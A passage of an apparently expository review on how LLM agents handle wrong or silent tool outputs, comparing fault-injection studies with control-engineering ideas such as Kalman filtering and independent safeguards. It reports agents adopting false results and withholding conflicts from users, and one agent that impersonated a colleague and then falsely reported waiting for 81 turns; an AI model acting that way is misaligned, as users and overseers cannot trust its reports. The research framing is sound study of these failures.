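Zhu and colleagues compared six open models on ToolMaze. With working tools, a model ten times larger had a task completion rate about 18 percentage points higher, but its rate of recovery from faults was only about 5 points higher. The models differ in age and developer, which could also explain these differences. In RetryRealistic, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered correctly in 33.0% of faulted runs, compared with 18.9% for the 8-billion version, and it fabricated less. Size therefore seems to help with faults, but less than it helps with ordinary tasks.

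The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary counterparts from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered equally often. In RetryRealistic, however, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers stopped agents from reasoning before each action.

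These experiments tested different things, because Kraishan compared separately trained models, while RetryRealistic ran the same four models with and without reasoning. Kraishan's judge also counted only what an agent said, so a model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was scored as having missed it. One of his three reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

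### Runs that end correctly anyway

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests the opposite. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally.

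Across 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5% of those judged still ended with the correct answer. In 54.8%, the agent reached that answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results, but usually not fluent false ones. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 71% to 78%.

Kraishan also compared the final state of files, bookings and other records after runs with a silent fault to the state the same model left after a fault-free run. They matched in 60.4% of the runs with a fault. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the faults made almost no measurable difference to the records. But the comparison doesn't cover what the agent told the user, so it doesn't detect cases where the agent read a wrong balance and repeated it but left every record correct.

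Naturally occurring tool errors can also be fairly harmless. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images, and had the agent commit to an answer before and after each tool call. In 309 sampled calls, the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9%. It could compare the tool's output with the image, though, much as a model that can do arithmetic can compare a tool's result with its own.

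### Brief errors and lasting errors

Control engineers would expect results to differ in this way, because feedback corrects a brief sensor error and leaves a lasting one in place. Suppose an estimator moves its estimate of a hall's temperature towards each new reading by a fraction $K$ of the gap between them. If the true temperature is steady, the error $\varepsilon$ of the estimate follows

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-K)\,\varepsilon_t + K\,d_t$$

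where $d_t$ is the sensor's own error at time $t$. Let $K$ be 0.3. A single reading that is 5 degrees too high pushes the estimate up by 1.5 degrees. Each correct reading then removes 30% of what is left, and after ten of them the error is about 0.04 degrees.

If the sensor reads 5 degrees too high every time, the estimate's error grows to 4.9 degrees after ten readings and settles at 5. A feedback controller set to 20 degrees then makes matters worse by turning the heating down until the estimate reaches 20, which leaves the hall at 15. The display looks normal because the controller has brought the reading to the target.

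The HotpotQA experiment resembles a single bad sensor reading. One output was false, every later one was genuine, and an agent that looks up two connected facts will often come across the same people and places again. In Dip and colleagues' count tasks, the API repeated its error on every call, and agents without a safeguard were usually wrong.

Two other features of the HotpotQA experiment probably raised its figure. The researchers used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, and models may know many of the answers from training, since the facts come from Wikipedia.

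But the length of the fault can't be the whole explanation, because RITE's faults were also brief and still halved the success rate. The formula assumes that a new reading arrives at every step, as it does with a thermometer. An agent gets a new reading only if it asks for one, and in RITE it seldom did.

ToolMaze tests both differences together. Its faults are visible or silent, and affect either the first call to a tool or every call. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as recovering if it repeats the call after a one-time fault, finds another route around a lasting one, or stops when there is no other route. On average, the nine models recovered from the following shares of faults, even with the warning in their prompt.

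| | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

When a tool returns an error message, it matters a lot whether the fault lasts, because agents nearly always think of retrying, which is enough for a brief fault but useless for a lasting one. The difference is much smaller with silent faults because agents rarely retry. This also explains why automatic retries helped so much with brief silent faults when Dip and colleagues tried them on ToolMaze, since one more call would have returned the correct value.

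### Whether a contradiction reached the agent

An agent can correct an error only if something contradicts it, and most experiments don't record whether anything did. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checked this for each run. It gave five models customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and shop, and injected faults in 1,191 runs. An agent counts as adopting the fault if it treats the false information as fact in any message or action, a slightly broader criterion than carrying it into the final answer.

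In one of the faults that He and colleagues study, the agent tries to change a flight booking and the tool reports success, but the booking stays the same. The agent can find this out by reading the booking again. Their main analysis of this fault covers 141 runs.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Adopted the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 57 | 17 |
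| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false report in 101 runs, or 72%. They had evidence against the report in time in only 17 of those runs and hadn't looked in the other 84, so the 72% doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking again first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false report once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it and adopted the report in all 30.

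The models differ in other ways too, so the table alone doesn't prove that checking the booking prevents the error. For stronger evidence, He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to read the booking again, and reran 115 cases. Runs in which the agent saw the unchanged booking in time fell from 54 to zero, and runs in which it adopted the false report rose from 76 to 115.

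But even a visible contradiction may have no effect. Another fault moved the return flight to a date before the outbound flight. The same response still showed the outbound date, so agents could have seen that the trip was impossible, but they adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs. Correct tool output does have to obey an exact rule here, that the return can't come before the departure, and a single line of code in the harness could have checked it.

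Timing also matters because some errors can't be undone. In 26 of the 27 runs in which the agent saw the unchanged booking too late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end. A test that scores only the last message would count these runs as recoveries, although the customer had already heard that the flight was changed. He and colleagues therefore treat preventing an error, withdrawing it and repairing its effects as separate achievements. This distinction matters a great deal for a payment but hardly at all for a HotpotQA question, where nothing happens until the agent answers.

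### What fault injection leaves out

Fault injection is a good way to show cause and effect. If two runs differ only in one tool result, a consistent difference in the outcome must come from that result. But agents vary from run to run even without faults, so the comparison needs several fault-free runs. Of Kraishan's runs with a silent fault, 40% ended differently, but so did 37% of the fault-free runs. A researcher with only one fault-free run per task might have blamed the fault for nearly all of that 40%.

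Success rates from these experiments are also more reliable than figures on how often agents notice a wrong result. RetryRealistic had two language models sort the same runs by behaviour, such as looping or drifting off the task, and the two agreed on only 67% of them. When the models only had to compare the final answer with the correct one, they agreed on 94%. He et al. tried several automatic methods for finding the step at which an agent first relied on a false value, and the best method picked the right step about half the time.

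Fault-injection experiments can't show how often tools return wrong results, because the researchers decide when each fault occurs. The mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues took from project discussions is more realistic than an invented one, but it gives only the proportions among reported failures, not how often a tool call fails.

Another objection is that simulated tools leave out some of the ways real ones fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* criticises test beds that store files as entries in a table and return fixed error messages. RetryRealistic uses real file permissions and a real local server instead, but only three of its nine faults come from the operating system or the server. Partial data, the fault that misled agents most often, is still artificial.

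Other studies omit such faults altogether. Iannillo and colleagues' injector replaces random words and characters but, as they acknowledge, never cuts a result short or leaves part of it out. RITE contains no outdated values, because its agents would have had no way to recognise them. A fuller set of faults could therefore raise or lower the average harm in either study.

Most injectors also falsify the answer to a correct request. In the audits of real services, including *SilentProbe*, the wrong result usually arose because the server couldn't interpret part of the request. An agent that repeats such a request will get the same wrong result, while one that rewords it may get the right one. An injector can't reproduce this difference if it falsifies the first result, or every result, regardless of how the request is worded.

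## One model both reads the result and decides what to do

Nobody can see what an agent's model has concluded from a tool's output until the model acts or answers, unless it writes out its reasoning first. Many control systems avoid this problem by separating the estimator from the controller.

### Designing the estimator and the controller apart

Control theory has a result that justifies splitting the work, called the separation principle. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, state it for a system that meets three conditions. The system is linear, so twice the heating produces twice the warming. The noise is Gaussian, which means it follows the normal distribution. The cost that the designer wants to keep low is quadratic, so it adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. The best command is then

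$$u = G\,\hat{x}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the best estimate of the state, expressed as a deviation from the target, and $G$ is the factor that would be best if the sensors showed the state exactly. The designer works out $G$ from the dynamics and the cost, and the estimator from the dynamics and the noise. If heating oil becomes more expensive, she changes only $G$. If she fits a noisier thermometer, she changes only the estimator.

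The estimator in this case is the Kalman filter, which also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, it works like the estimator in the heated hall, but calculates the fraction $K$ instead of taking it as given:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the estimate's error before the reading, and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. The hall's $K$ of 0.3 would be right if $P$ were 0.3 and $R$ were 0.7. The gap between the reading and the estimate would then have a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of one degree. A reading 5 degrees too high is five standard deviations away, which noise alone would produce about once in 1.7 million readings, so the estimator can discard it before the controller uses it.

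### Where separation fails in ordinary control

Few real plants meet all three conditions, and even the classic case is harder to prove than it looks. Georgiou and Lindquist write that the early literature often made the mistake of assuming, without proof, that the estimate's error doesn't depend on how the controller behaves. They also mention a popular textbook that claimed the principle held "without qualification" but proved it only for linear controllers.

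The separation principle is false for some systems. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) covers sensors whose readings depend on the product of the state and the command. This is roughly the situation of a robot that judges distance from how fast its camera view shifts, because the camera gives no distance information while the robot stands still. The best command balances reaching the goal against improving the distance estimate, so the designer can't ignore estimation when choosing it. The principle can also fail when control is split between two controllers with different information. Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step example of this in 1968, and nobody has yet found its optimal solution.

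The error variance $P$ can also be misleading, because a Kalman filter calculates it from the noise that the designer assumed, not from the readings that arrive. If a thermometer has an unknown bias, $P$ stays small even though the temperature estimate is wrong.

Engineers still use separate estimators and controllers in many systems where the separation principle doesn't strictly hold, and accept some loss of performance. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) sets out a more general form of the principle, in which the estimator passes the controller a whole probability distribution over the possible states. This distribution is often difficult to compute. Separation helps with fault checking even when the control isn't optimal, because another program can examine the explicit estimate and its stated uncertainty.

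An agent is more like the robot than the heating system, because its queries determine what it learns. So even if an agent had a proper estimator, designing the estimator separately from the part that chooses actions might not be optimal.

### What an agent has instead

When a tool returns a count of 120, the harness adds "120" to the model's input, and the model's next words depend on all of that text. No component stores a separate estimate of how many records there are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how a false belief can persist in this setup. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. No tool had failed. The belief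 that Alex had been asked existed only in the agent's text. A program that tracked who had received which message would have exposed the mistake at once.

The agent also has no $P$ and no $R$. Most tools don't state how often they are wrong, and, as Du and Chan concede, the model's own error rate is unknown too. The model must still give a result some weight, and that weight comes from training and the prompt. One experiment in *ToolGate* suggests how large it is. The experiment asked a model whether a certain object was visible in photographs that always showed it. When a tool report confirmed the object, the model's probability of answering yes averaged 0.993. When the report said the tool had not detected the object, the probability fell to 0.142, although the photograph was the same and no engineer had decided that the text should outweigh it to that extent.

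The third difference, which Schneier and Raghavan also point out, is that data, goals and instructions share one stream of text. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models, now old, and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. According to *ASIDE* (2025), a conventional model represents a word the same way whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, and has to infer which from context. This is why a tool output, unlike a numeric reading, can carry an instruction. ASIDE rotates the internal representations of data so that they differ from those of instructions. This may help against stray instructions, but it would do little about a wrong count, since a model can correctly treat "120" as data and still rely on it.

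### Fourteen models with three unreliable tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight agents give to false results. They ran 14 models with three tools and altered only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer.

The first tool was a web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted smoothly into the text. In the main condition, the wrong answer was plausible, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current chancellor.

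The second was a sub-agent, a language model that summarises a document on request. The 45 documents were well-known research papers, papers too recent to be in any model's training data, and nineteenth-century novels. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, a false summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, attributed its results to convolution instead of attention.

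The third was a code executor for 300 calculations. Yang and colleagues multiplied every number in its output by a fixed factor, which made the size of the result between 1% and 100% too large or too small. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate here counts only runs in which the false content reached the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

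| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages, and the models differed a lot. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the wrong results and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%. But none of the models resisted all three tools, and Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the false search answers. Yang and colleagues also tried four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on 90 of the search questions. These models' adoption rates ranged from 49% to 59%.

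Errors in two tools added up. Six of the models did 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. They answered more than 98% of them correctly when both tools worked, and between 20% and 26% when both returned false results.

### Whether the model's knowledge can replace the physical model

Most tools have no equation that predicts their output, but the model could predict it from what it learned in training. If it predicts that a search for the first animal to orbit the Earth will return Laika, and the search returns Albert II, the difference works like a residual.

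The override rate tests this idea under favourable conditions, because it includes only cases in which the model's own answer was right. The rate was 56.4% for search, but it should have been close to zero if prior knowledge protected agents the way an equation protects a plant. All 14 models named Laika without a tool, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

Knowledge helps to some extent. Agents adopted 59.7% of false search answers on facts that never change and 76.6% on facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to know. But the override rates were nearly the same, at 54% and 56%. The effect is clearer for calculations. Agents adopted 13% of wrong results for additions and 57% for logarithms, and the override rates were almost identical to these adoption rates. The models thus seem to trust their own answer more when the calculation is easy,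 as a good estimator would.

One might object that an agent which gives up a correct answer isn't necessarily making a mistake, since it doesn't know that its answer is correct. Suppose a model gets one calculation in ten wrong, and a code executor gets one in a thousand wrong. When they disagree, leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the odds that the executor is right are

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999}{0.9 \times 0.001} = 111$$

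so the model should accept the executor's result. If the executor were wrong one time in ten, the odds would be even. The right response to the same disagreement therefore depends on the tool's error rate, and in these experiments the agents had no figure for it. Yang and colleagues falsified every successful call, whereas the models had presumably learned from code that ran properly.

This makes the override rate a poor measure of irrationality, but prior knowledge still doesn't replace a physical model. The language model lacks that knowledge for many of the questions that make a tool necessary, such as how many rooms a hotel has free. Where the knowledge exists, neither the language model nor the harness has an error variance for it, so there is no principled threshold for rejecting the tool's result.

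When a sub-agent reported on long documents and the agents answered four-option questions about them, the override rate reached 91.9%, but some of the correct answers that the agents gave up were probably lucky guesses. The models had answered only 40% of these questions correctly on their own, and random guessing gets at least two of three attempts right 16% of the time.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

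Yang and colleagues also presented the same kind of false content to six models as a tool's output, as information from the user, or under a heading that marked it as context.

| Source of the false content | Adopted as tool output | Adopted from the user | Adopted as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

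For search results and summaries, the presentation made little difference, apart from a rise under the context heading. But wrong calculations misled the agents in 40.2% of runs when they came from the tool and in 1.8% when the user supplied them. The models could evidently do most of these calculations, and did so when a user gave them a number.

The difference cannot be attributed entirely to trust in tools. The prompt for the tool runs told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, so ignoring the result was in a sense disobeying. Yang and colleagues point out that the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the exchange.

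Even with this explanation, the result is a problem for treating the model as an estimator. In a Kalman filter, the weight of a reading depends on two variances, and changing the controller's goal doesn't affect it. In an agent, an instruction about how to do the task can apparently change which number the model treats as correct, or at least which number it reports.

### Noticing a fault without acting on it

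There is evidence that agents often notice something odd about the wrong results they adopt, so a better detector may not solve much of the problem. Nearly every model made more calls with the corrupted code executor than with a working one, which suggests that the models were trying to check its results.

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning of six models in runs where the agent had adopted the wrong value. For two Qwen models, the full reasoning is available. With the code executor, it mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. For the GPT models, the share with a mention of a conflict was below 15%, but their provider releases only summaries of the reasoning, so this figure can't be compared with those for the Qwen models.

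Across search and code, the final answer contained a warning in only 4.2% of the runs in which the agent had adopted false content. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its search runs. Without Muse Glimmer, the figure is 1.5%. Failing to warn the user is harder to excuse than adopting the false content, because an agent that has good reason to prefer the tool's number can still mention that it calculated a different one.

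The reasoning figures, however, cover only runs that ended with the wrong value, so they don't measure how often noticing a conflict led an agent to reject that value. The larger Qwen model adopted the wrong result in only 19% of all its runs with the code executor, and in many of the others it presumably noticed the conflict and rejected the result. The label "conflict" also included remarks about rounding or formatting, and the automatic judge applied it somewhat more often than human annotators did.

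How the executor was broken may also explain part of the behaviour. It multiplied results by the same factor throughout a problem, so an agent that doubted a result and reran the code got the same wrong number. Testing the executor on a known quantity, as an engineer would test a suspect instrument, would have revealed the fault. With a factor of 1.3, the executor would have returned 2.6 for 1 + 1, and the agent could then have divided the original result by 1.3 to correct it.

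Other studies also find that agents can notice a problem without recovering from it. Kraishan reports that agents which noticed a fault were only modestly more likely to recover, and that the link weakened when he allowed for differences between models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar gap one step earlier, when a model decides whether to call a tool. In most of the errors, the model's internal state correctly indicated whether it needed a tool, but the model did the opposite.

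Wang and colleagues looked for the same gap in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or check flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the false belief or wrong state.

These percentages would surely be lower in a sample that included successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence. Most of the errors also began with the agents' own decisions or inventions rather than with a faulty tool. The language model that annotated the errors had access to the whole run, which makes contrary evidence easier to spot than it was for the agent at the time.

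### What a probe result does not prove

Yang and colleagues looked for further signs of detection in the internal activations of three open models. They recorded the activations just after the code executor's first result, before the model wrote anything more. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish correct results from corrupted ones based on these activations. They used only runs in which the agent accepted the result.

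The metric for the probes is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen corrupted result a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. The three probes reached 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000 on problems held out from training.

So the activations differ reliably between correct and corrupted results, even when the agent goes on to accept both. The probe doesn't establish that the model knew a result was wrong. Yang and colleagues trained it with labels that the model never had, and a probe can find information that the network contains but doesn't use.

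The information a probe detects may also be more superficial than "this is wrong". The sum of two numbers with three decimals has at most three decimals, but multiplying it by an arbitrary factor can produce many more. A probe that responded to long strings of digits would do well on such problems even if the model did not represent the result as wrong. It might then fail on a wrong count from a database, where 120 looks as ordinary as 30.

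To show that the model uses the information, one has to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues tried this as a remedy, and the results varied by model.

### Thirty-one mathematics problems

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, used a different design that separates the decision to check from whether the check succeeds. They gave 31 mathematics problems to two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible wrong one. With working tools and no checking procedure, both models solved every problem the researchers could grade. With one wrong result, Haiku solved 21 of 29 and Sonnet 22 of 27.

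In another version, the harness stopped each agent when it first submitted an answer and prompted it to check its work. Both models then solved all of the problems. In two further versions, the agents had an optional verifier and did barely better than with none. They called it in only 26 of 109 runs, although 25 of those 26 ended with the correct answer.

When agents with an optional verifier checked the result in any way, even informally, they nearly always reached the correct answer. When they didn't check, they reached it in 12 of 31 runs. This fits the idea that agents can often find an error but don't reliably look for it. It seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that agents saw the conflict and adopted the wrong value anyway. The findings probably differ because only one result was false here, so a second call returned the correct value and resolved the conflict. In 11 of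 the 55 runs with the compulsory check, the agent simply repeated the same call.

The samples are small, with fewer than 30 runs with a wrong result for each combination of model and procedure. The improvement from compulsory checking was statistically significant for Haiku but not for Sonnet. Agents also chose when to check, and may have checked mainly when the error was obvious. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi add that the problems are easy enough to solve mentally, which wouldn't be true of most tasks that need a tool.

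### Errors that only a reader would catch

A combined reader and planner also has an advantage, because it can judge a result by what it means. In one of Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's problems, the agent had to solve

$$x^2 - 11x + 24 = 0$$

and the tool returned only the solution 8. This is a number of the right type and a reasonable size. It even satisfies the equation, so substituting it back would reveal nothing. But Haiku remarked that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, factored the expression, and found the missing 3. A harness could contain a rule for this too, but someone would have to think of it first, and the model applied the rule without being told.

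Yang and colleagues found similar evidence on a larger scale. Agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong results that kept the original sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. A range check on a calculator has to accept negative numbers, but a model that has read the question can detect that a negative result is wrong when dividing one positive number by another.

In another condition of the search experiment, the false answer came from an unrelated question, so a page might name "11" as Germany's chancellor. Agents adopted 12.6% of these answers, compared with 68.0% of the plausible ones. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers more often, at 36.9%, though an invented name is hard to recognise for anyone who doesn't already know the right one.

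Summaries are perhaps the best case for this kind of check, because they have to satisfy hardly any exact relations. Agents repeated the false claim in their answers for 24.0% of the well-known papers and 55.4% of the recent ones. Some of the difference may come from agents that left the claim out without detecting that it was false. But a schema would have accepted all of these summaries, while a model trained on text about the Transformer had at least some chance of rejecting the claim about convolution.

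## Tests of control-engineering practices on agents

Agents often notice that a result looks wrong but report the result anyway, so better warnings may not help much unless something other than the agent acts on them. Control engineers have several ways to limit the damage from a bad sensor reading, and researchers have tried versions of many of them on agents.

### Deciding outside the controller

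A gas boiler usually has a cut-out that shuts off the burner if the water gets too hot. It works independently of the controller that regulates the burner, so it still protects the boiler when the controller is at fault. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a counterpart for agents. The harness checks every tool result, using the count identity for counts. If a result fails, the harness repeats the call once. If the new result fails an exact check too, the harness deletes the value before the model reads the response. If the agent still reports an unchecked count, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it replaces the answer with a statement that the count cannot be determined.

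The main test used questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records, so no model could know the answers from training. The API returned only a count, and in each faulted run it had one of six faults, which repeated on every call. Seven open models each did the 36 tasks twice under every fault and twice without a fault.

| Safeguard | Wrong answers under faults | Lowest and highest model | Right answers without faults |
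|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the value | 1.7% | 0% and 4% | 84.9% |

The warning named the condition whose check had failed. Agents took some notice of it but still gave the number. With an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 in fault-free runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem.

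A short addition to the prompt gave the agent permission to say that the count could not be determined. This permission made a large difference when combined with the warning, but almost no difference without it (73.3% wrong). The tasks asked for a number, which may have made agents reluctant to reply with anything else. Even with permission, one model gave a wrong answer in 59% of its runs, so a developer would need to test this method on the particular model before relying on it.

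Dip and colleagues also separated detecting a fault from deciding what to do about it. A second language model judged each count, using either the response alone or the response and the results of the harness's extra queries. Either the agent received this verdict as advice, or the harness used it to decide whether to withhold the count.

| What the judge had | Wrong answers if it advised | Wrong answers if the harness blocked |
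|---|---|---|
| The response alone | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The response and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Neither blocking nor evidence helped on its own. Blocking without evidence failed because a wrong count looks like a right one. The judge that had the extra queries but could not block flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, and the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those.

Removing the failed count from the agent's view also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible. Agents then kept changing the query until one passed, and reported its count even though that query answered a different question. In this variant, 8.8% of answers were wrong on average, and 24.8% for the worst model.

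Three newer models, all from OpenAI, had the same weakness.

| Model | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without a safeguard, but a warning was nearly enough to prevent them. On fault-free tasks, however, the warning lowered the three models' average share of right answers from 92.1% to 71.8%, while having the harness withhold failed values raised it to 98.1%. These runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, where the study was done. The company doesn't allow the logs to be released, so outsiders can't recount the results or find out why the warning lowered accuracy.

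The 1.7% applies to faults that the count identity was designed to detect. After freezing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining wrong answers came from matching words by their stem and double-counting some records, two faults that can leave the identity true. The harness never released a wrong count when its check had failed, but a user who treated every released count as verified would be wrong about half the time on these faults.

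Withholding data also requires an exact check. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of longer workflows, only rules learned from past responses were available, and they raised too many false alarms to justify withholding data, so the harness only issued warnings. It completed 36.0% of the tasks with silent faults, compared with 32.7% for the best combination of published methods. The small gain came from repeating the call, which helps when a fault is brief.

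### Making faults loud

Engineers prefer sensors that fail in a recognisable way. Many industrial sensors signal the bottom of their range with a current of 4 milliamperes rather than zero. A broken wire carries no current, so the controller can distinguish it from a low reading. The counterpart for a tool is an API that rejects any request it can't interpret.

*SilentProbe* tested the simplest way to do this. When the researchers added a formal list of accepted department terms to the people-search service's schema, silent failures on this filter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Formal lists also ended the semantic downgrade, in which agents asked for "used" cars when the user wanted certified ones. On the two additional services, that error occurred in 23 of 179 attempts without the lists and in none of 176 with them.

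A list of allowed values can prevent faults, because the model can choose from it, and help detect them, because a program can reject anything outside it. Here the lists helped almost entirely by preventing faults. With the lists in place, the models chose a value outside them in only 3 of 395 calls, so a validator would have had hardly anything to reject.

A list like this has to come from someone who knows the terms, such as the provider of the service. The *SilentProbe* researchers had to guess them and may have missed some, and a gap in the list would make a valid request impossible. They recommend that providers who won't publish a formal list at least write out all the terms in the description. They consider a single example introduced by "e.g." the most dangerous wording, because it encourages the model to invent similar terms.

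The content of the error message probably matters as well. In the study, all 113 rejections by the gateway named the faulty parameter and its accepted values, while the 14 rejections by vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". *SilentProbe* argues that an agent can repair its request after a gateway message like these but can only guess after the vendor message.

A trial on real APIs supports this. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine research databases with one filter name wrong. The harness rejected any parameter that a database didn't officially list and returned the permitted names. This check alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised right ones from 3.5% to 70.8%, and all of SilentGuard's checks together did no better.

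The gain depended on whether the correct filter appeared in the list. On the five databases where it did, agents with the full harness gave the right count in 80% to 100% of runs. On the other four, they did so in 26% to 63% of runs. Those databases require the filter inside the search text, in a syntax missing from the faulty documentation, so agents could learn from the rejection that their request was wrong but not what to write instead.

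The parameter check couldn't help with iNaturalist's dates, where the documentation gave the right parameter name but the wrong date format. Every answer was wrong with that check alone. SilentGuard's test with a different filter value reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right. In the rest, the agents said they couldn't determine the count.

### Flagging doubtful values

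A validity flag is useful in a plant because an engineer has programmed the controller to act on it. When a value is flagged "bad", the controller ignores it and may hold the last good one. An estimator can instead give a doubtful sensor less weight by using a larger noise variance for it.

Yang and colleagues tried labels of this kind on false search results. They told six models to consider the labels when choosing information and measured how often the models adopted the false answer.

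| Label on the false results | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |

The label "Low" reduced adoption by five points, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounts for nearly half of that. Some of this small effect may not come from what the label means, because labels naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source each lowered adoption by three to four points. Perhaps any label, along with the instruction to consider it, makes a model slightly more careful.

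These models answered about half of the questions correctly without a search. Taken literally, a reliability of 0.10 means that the source is wrong nine times out of ten, so the models should have preferred their own answer in almost every case. An estimator with these figures would have given the search result very little weight, but the agents gave it almost as much weight as before.

Instructions in the prompt had somewhat larger effects. The three instructions were to compare results with the model's own knowledge, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and to disclose conflicts to the user.

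| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The figures are adoption rates. Comparing lowered them most for search and summaries, but it also reduced accuracy by three to four points when those tools worked correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend the instruction to verify, which barely reduced accuracy. In their experiment, though, repeat calls to the same tool also returned falsified content, so verification had little chance to succeed. It would probably work better against brief faults.

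Training also did little to make the models more sceptical. The best of four training methods for search showed the model pairs of responses and rewarded the one that resisted the false result. It lowered adoption of false results by one to five points. Another method, which rewarded correct answers, raised adoption in two of three models. Yang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations by adding the average difference between the activations for corrupted and correct results. At the strongest setting, all three models adopted fewer wrong results from the code executor but also became less accurate when its results were correct.

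The warning in the SilentGuard experiment had a much stronger basis than these labels because it followed a failed test of the value itself, yet it reduced wrong answers by only four points in the open models. The weak step comes after the flag, because a plant's controller has a fixed rule for handling a bad reading, whereas a model receives the flag as more text.

### Adding a separate monitor

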